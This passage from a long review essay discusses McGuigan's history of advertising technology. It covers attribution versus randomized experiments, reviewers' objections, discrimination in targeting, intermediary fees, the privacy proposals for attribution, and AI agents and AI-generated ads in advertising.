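Mail-order companies had long kept records of this kind. A company could print a different code on the order form in each mailing, so it could trace each order to a mailing. Meyers writes that only this method has let marketers definitively connect an ad to a sale. That claim is slightly too strong, since the code can't show whether the customer would have ordered anyway, perhaps from last year's catalog.

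A company that sold soap through grocery stores had no order form on which to print a code linking a sale to an ad. In the 1920s and 1940s, researchers tried "pantry audits", checking what people had in their homes. Digital advertising seemed to solve the problem by giving every ad something like a mail-order code. McGuigan calls ad servers "evidence machines", a phrase that Meyers quotes.

A simple attribution system gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, and a multi-touch system divides it among several ads. Both credit ads with every recorded sale, including those that would have happened without any ad.

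Suppose a company spends $5,000 to show an ad to 10,000 people, and 500 of them buy the product. A system that credits the ad with all 500 sales reports a cost of $10 per sale. But if 450 of 10,000 comparable people who don't see the ad also buy the product, the ad caused only about 50 sales, at about $100 each. If the company makes $40 on each sale before advertising costs, the attribution report shows a profit of $15,000, while the comparison shows a loss of about $3,000.

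A comparable group is hard to find. McGuigan repeated an old joke to Fast Company that the best way to get coupons redeemed is to hand them out to customers as they walk into your store. Targeting software does something similar when it picks out people who are already likely to buy. They will buy more than other people even if the ad is useless, so comparing them with people who didn't see it will overstate the ad's effect. The reliable solution is to choose at random who can see the ad.

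In *Close Enough?* (2023), Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer tested whether good data could replace random assignment. They took 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, where the random groups showed each ad's actual effect, and tried to estimate the same effects without the random control group. To do this, they compared people who had seen the ad with people who hadn't and adjusted for the differences between them. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than most advertisers can get.

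The adjustments didn't work well. For outcomes near the end of the buying process, such as purchases, the median increase in the experiments was 5 percent. The better of the two statistical methods estimated 24 percent, and the other estimated 64 percent. Both methods were far more careful than crediting the last click, so there is little reason to think ordinary attribution is more accurate. The results come from one company's platform, but *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) points to a similar problem in search advertising, where experiments show that attribution can credit ads for users who would have arrived anyway.

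Attribution can also miss sales. A person might see an ad on one site and buy the product from a different shop that never reports the purchase. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains that a randomized comparison avoids this error by counting each group's total purchases, wherever they happen.

Experiments have their own weakness, because chance can hide an ad's effect. In the invented example, with 10,000 people in each group, chance alone could easily move the difference by dozens of sales. The usual 95 percent range runs from about 9 *fewer* sales to 109 more, so the advertiser couldn't rule out that the ad did nothing. With 100,000 people in each group, a budget of $50,000 and the same buying rates, each extra sale would probably cost between about $73 and $159. That range is precise enough to act on if a sale brings in $40, but few advertisers can run a test that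 large for every ad and every audience.

*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) therefore treats experiments as the true measure of an ad's effect but finds them "too noisy and too coarse" to divide up credit alone. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* uses them to correct an attribution system that runs all the time. This is a sensible compromise, though the advertiser still relies on a model between experiments.

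McGuigan told Fast Company that separating advertising's influence from everything else that affects a purchase is "virtually impossible". That is too pessimistic about a campaign's average effect, which a large enough experiment can measure. But he is right that the older goal of tracing each sale to the ad that caused it is out of reach. In the example, the ad made the difference for about 50 of the 500 buyers, but no experiment can identify which 50.

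Advertisers have always feared that their ads don't work, and McGuigan thinks part of the industry profits from this fear. He calls the anxiety "really productive" because it brings investment to companies that say they can settle the question. It also gives data brokers and technical experts a market. An advertiser that distrusts its current figures will often pay for better ones, which usually require more data about people.

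Many of the firms that supply the proof also earn money from the advertising, as Amazon does when it measures ads it sells, so they have a clear incentive to report results that favor the seller. But the results don't always favor the seller. The 663 experiments that showed how badly the usual substitutes for experiments perform were run on Facebook, which depends on advertising revenue.

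## The book's argument about power and what reviewers questioned

McGuigan uses this history to argue that adtech's harms come from the business it serves, so better technology won't remove them. If advertisers wanted to identify and rank people long before they could track anyone online, banning one kind of tracking will probably lead them to look for another. The argument rests on several independent claims, and reviewers accepted some more readily than others.

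The academic reviews came from several fields. Meyers, a historian of broadcast advertising, reviewed the book for *Business History Review*, and Hessler reviewed it for the *International Journal of Communication*. Both admired the research. Mellet (2024) wrote a five-page review in the French journal *Réseaux*. His Cairn.info page describes him as a sociologist at Sciences Po who studies digital marketing and has written about how advertising professionals dealt with European data protection law. The MIT Press Podcast ran an hour-long interview about the book in September 2023. McGuigan's page at the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media lists no prizes for it.

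### Old ambitions and new companies

McGuigan argues that adtech's aims are older than the web. Accounts of the book give different starting dates, which fit different aims. The broadest aim, using new calculating technology to process information about customers, fits the late 1800s. Regular market research by agencies fits 1915, and planning with computers and models fits the 1950s. The book gives most space to the postwar story. In the table of contents at Schweitzer Online, the chapter on early calculation is 22 pages long, and the two on management science are about 60 pages together.

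"Data-driven surveillance", which the publisher's summary also traces to the 1950s, fits that decade less well. Agencies then worked mostly with samples, such as households that had agreed to report their viewing, and estimated everyone else's behavior from them instead of keeping a record of each person. Mail-order companies did keep such records, and in television, the cable companies' subscriber databases of the 1980s are a closer precedent.

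Other historians go back further. According to Shepard's (2024) review, the essays in *Surveillance Capitalism in America*, edited by Josh Lauer and Kenneth Lipartito, find the main features of surveillance capitalism throughout American history, including in slavery and the monitoring of employees. But the further back such a history goes, the less it explains about adtech, such as why a newspaper's website auctions ad space while the page loads.

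Similar promises in 1961 and 2023 could mean that the later companies inherited the idea or that they arrived at it independently. McGuigan told Fast Company that adtech firms offer "new wine that's really in an old bottle" without noticing the bottle's age. They could still have inherited the idea, since people often use methods without knowing who devised them, and some links are direct. Donovan Data Systems, for example, which processed the big agencies' media buys in the 1970s, merged with a rival in 2012 to form Mediaocean, which sells advertising software to agencies. But the auctions for ad positions that search companies began in the late 1990s don't closely resemble anything in the plans for spot television.

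McGuigan's own explanation is that the need to sell attention and influence buyers keeps creating the same pressures. Those pressures could produce similar methods in different periods, even if the later methods weren't inherited from the earlier ones.

Netflix offers a rough test of McGuigan's explanation. It sold subscriptions without ads for years, then introduced a cheaper plan with ads in late 2022. Within three years it had built its own system for selling and targeting ads, as the explanation predicts. But Netflix had long recorded what its subscribers watched to recommend programs, so advertising isn't the only reason companies collect this kind of data.

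McGuigan accepts that accident can also play a part alongside these pressures. Mark Zuckerberg told the journalist Steven Levy that Facebook moved ads into its main feed in 2012 because phone screens had no room for a column at the side. The move greatly increased Facebook's advertising revenue, but it seems to have had more to do with the size of phones than with any long-held ambition of the advertising business.

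### "Discrimination is the point"

McGuigan calls adtech systems "difference engines", the name of a calculating machine Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. "The purpose of data-driven marketing is to identify and isolate difference," he writes in a passage Hessler quotes, and concludes that "discrimination is the point". An advertiser that valued everyone's attention equally would have little reason to pay for data about them.

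This is why less biased data wouldn't satisfy him. Suppose a bank wants to offer a low-interest credit card only to well-off households. A town has 400 well-off households and 600 others, and the bank's data is wrong about one in five of each group. The bank shows the offer to 320 well-off households and, by mistake, to 120 others. If the 80 well-off households it misses are mostly Black, critics have good reason to call the data biased. Perfect data would correct that injustice, because the bank would reach all 400 well-off households. But the 120 others would lose the offer, and the number of households excluded would rise from 560 to 600.

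Hessler finds this a helpful answer to critics who hope to make the system fair by training it on less discriminatory data or giving it fuller profiles of people. Better data makes the sorting more accurate but doesn't resolve objections to the sorting itself.

McGuigan's claim gets some of its force, though, from the word "discrimination," which can mean telling things apart or treating people unfairly. Showing dog food ads to dog owners is discrimination only in the first, harmless sense. The claim becomes a serious charge when the differences concern money, health or race and the ad offers a loan, a home or a job.

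The law can also restrict the sorting without improving the data. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to build a system for housing ads that would make the people who saw an ad more similar, in sex and estimated race, to the wider group eligible to see it. In linear programming terms, this adds a constraint, so the software still searches for profitable differences between people but can't exploit all of them.

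### Fees and tax deductions

McGuigan also claims that adtech moves wealth upward. Hessler reports two ways this happens: companies can deduct advertising from their taxes, and the structure of the transactions lets intermediaries collect fees on all sorts of services. She also lists damage to local journalism, independent creative workers and the environment, but says that in McGuigan's account, the core function of data optimization is to give more power to corporations that already have it.

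A recent television campaign gives some idea of the size of the fees. In August 2026, Scott Ensign, chief strategy officer of the agency Butler/Till, described the campaign, which AI software had planned and run. PPC Land (2026) reports that it cut supply chain and technology costs by 80 percent and bought 40 percent more impressions on the same budget. If the price of an impression stayed the same, these figures imply that fees would otherwise have taken about a third of the money. On a $300 budget, fees would have taken $100 and left $200 for advertising. Cutting the fees to $20 leaves $280, which is 40 percent more. One campaign can't represent the whole market, but a third is far more than the old 15 percent commission.

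The tax point is weaker. The US taxes company profits at a federal rate of 21 percent, so deducting $100 of advertising saves a company $21, but so does deducting $100 of wages or rent. Advertising does have a tax advantage over an office building. A company can usually deduct the whole cost of ads at once, even if they build a reputation that lasts for years, while it has to spread the cost of the building over decades.

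Whether the money moves upward depends on who would otherwise have had it. It does, as McGuigan describes, when Google takes a fee from what would have been a local newspaper's revenue, but not when Coca-Cola pays a fee to a small software firm. Cheap self-service ads also let a bakery advertise to its neighborhood, which few bakeries could afford to do on television.

### If the ads don't work

Meyers asks whether sorting audiences is "a hazard—to equity, to justice, to sustainability", as McGuigan says in his conclusion. She points out that the industry's promoters and its critics both assume that advertising has strong effects. The promoters have an obvious motive, since they sell influence, and she wonders how many of their claims are puffery. Critics who believe those claims may be condemning a power that adtech doesn't have.

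This objection applies less to McGuigan than to many critics. He told Fast Company that many people think adtech doesn't work particularly well and that a lot of it relies on "magical thinking". But he does attribute some influence to Google and Meta, writing in a phrase Meyers quotes that they can "configure choice architectures", meaning that they arrange people's options in ways that affect what they choose.

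Most of McGuigan's argument would hold even if ads persuaded almost nobody. Companies would still have collected the data, and intermediaries would still have taken fees for a worthless service. A newspaper with poor readers would still earn less if advertisers believed those readers weren't worth reaching. And someone who never heard about a job because they weren't shown the ad still couldn't apply for it.

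If ads didn't work, the charge of manipulation would fail. The charge about sustainability would weaken, since ads that sell nothing don't add to consumption, although the computers would still use electricity. Even the harm of exclusion depends on how much the ads matter. In the Facebook experiments, the median ad raised purchases by about 5 percent, so the average person loses very little by missing an ad for shoes. Missing the only notice of an apartment could do much more harm. The answer to Meyers therefore varies with the product, and McGuigan's case is strongest for a small share of all advertising.

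Meyers also doubts that advertisers shape the media as much as critics suppose. Media companies have to please audiences too, and people were interested in sex and violence long before mass advertising. She considers it debatable "which is the dog and which is the tail". This is a fair objection to blaming adtech for what gets made, but it doesn't address the data or the fees.

Hessler's main reservation is that audiences are missing from the book. McGuigan studies institutions, so he says little about how people experienced adtech or about its direct effects on marginalized groups. She notes that he draws on the media scholar Ien Ang, whose *Desperately Seeking the Audience* (1991) treated television ratings as the industry's way of talking about viewers and not as a fact about them. In Hessler's reading, Ang's work implied that scholars should study actual viewers. That research would also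 help answer Meyers. To show that sorting harmed people, a historian would need to know who missed which offers and what they did instead, and trade journalists had little reason to record this.

### Reform and the privacy tools

McGuigan told Fast Company that he wasn't convinced small reforms could fix lax data control, surveillance and profiling without changing the business's priorities. He thinks privacy rules and antitrust action would probably help, though they could have unforeseen consequences. The larger question for him is how to organize media to serve public life in a democracy. He called that "politically fraught" and didn't offer a plan.

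In *Private attributes*, McGuigan, Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues (2025) analyzed documents in which Meta, Google and Apple each proposed a reform of attribution that would solve some of its privacy problems. In one common design, the phone or browser records that someone tapped a shoe ad and later bought the shoes. It then sends the advertiser a delayed or deliberately imprecise report that doesn't identify the buyer.

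In these documents, privacy mainly meant anonymity, limited access to individuals' information, and protection from third-party tracking. The shoe buyer would get some of each, because the advertiser wouldn't learn who bought the shoes, fewer companies would see the record, and an outside data broker would find it harder to follow the buyer from the ad to the shop.

McGuigan and colleagues applied a different standard, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. It requires information to move in ways that fit the setting where people gave it. A patient who tells a doctor about a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not an employer. Anonymity alone doesn't meet this standard. Someone who buys rash cream online may be supplying data to an advertising system they know nothing about, even if nobody can identify them from the aggregated data. They concluded that the proposals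 failed to achieve meaningful privacy and used the language of privacy to advance commercial interests.

The verdict on privacy seems a little harsh, since an advertiser that receives only totals can do less harm than one that has a person's browsing history. The commercial point is easier to accept, because under a rule against third-party tracking, Google and Meta could still use what they learn about people on their own services.

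Google later dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. These cookies let outside companies follow people between websites. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire its attribution tool and most of the related technology, citing low adoption. Apple kept its own measurement tools. Meta had developed its proposal with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and took it to the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards.

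Google's decision to drop these tools and keep cookies counts slightly against the idea that the tools were meant to give it an advantage over competitors, because a company doesn't usually abandon something that does. But keeping cookies also suited Google, since it sells ads. The change certainly supports McGuigan's doubts about letting the industry reform itself, because Chrome's users were relying on a plan that Google could cancel.

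### AI agents and AI-made ads

In 2023 McGuigan told the Annenberg School for Communication that AI was "the latest act in a long-running play". He expected it to intensify surveillance and discrimination, and to enrich companies that already controlled data, computing power and bottlenecks. He also thought its promoters were reviving the themes used to sell automation in the mid-twentieth century.

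By 2026, AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own, were buying ads. On August 24, the social network X released a connection that lets an outside AI model manage an advertising account. PPC Land counts 23 tools, ten of which can make changes. An agent can create a campaign, choose its targets and move its budget, but a new campaign stays paused until the agent sends a separate command to start it. Meta had opened its system to agents in April and also let them make changes. Google's version, released in 2025, only let agents read the data.

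Ensign expects human buyers to remain but to be "heavily augmented by agentic technology", which is close to the power shovel that BBDO's president promised media planners. Google has tested a loading screen on phones that shows the words "Evaluating sponsored results" beside the logo of Gemini, its AI model. PPC Land points out that this presents the choice of ads as the work of AI rather than the result of an auction.

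The use of computers in advertising has changed more than the sales talk about it. None of the nine agencies that Timebuyer described in 1966 let a computer choose stations. In Ensign's campaign, the software read a brief in ordinary language, built the media strategy, set up the campaign and adjusted its pace and targeting. McGuigan's history is largely one of failures, but automating this work is no longer one of them.

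His prediction about dominant companies has mixed support so far. The platforms decide what an outside agent may do, which is the kind of bottleneck he had in mind. But most of the savings in Ensign's campaign came from removing layers of fees, so some intermediaries lost income. And X named Claude Code, another company's agent, as a way to use the new connection alongside its own model, Grok.

AI-made ads are harder to fit into McGuigan's account, because he concentrates on media departments and largely leaves aside the people who write and design ads. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an experiment by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura for an outdoor-activities company. Their system generated background images for Instagram ads and used live results to search for ones that would perform well and suit the brand. For every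 10,000 times an ad appeared, the system's images got about 98 clicks, a professional designer's got 65, and images from an AI optimized only for beauty got 78.

Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system's images got 338 clicks per 10,000, against 324 for the company's current human-designed campaign. The system's lead had fallen from about 51 percent to 4 percent, though the designers had made new ads since it was trained. Daviet and Nishimura counted clicks, which don't show whether the better images sold more trips.

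BBDO's computer chose from 47 options that people had listed, while the newer system produced its own options and then chose among them, which no one in the 1961 demonstration proposed. It still optimized in the old sense, with clicks as the measure and the brand's standards as the limits. The experiment also has a direct historical link to earlier advertising optimization. It was published in *Marketing Science*, a journal of INFORMS, the professional association for operations research, whose first president, John Little, had helped build MEDIAC.
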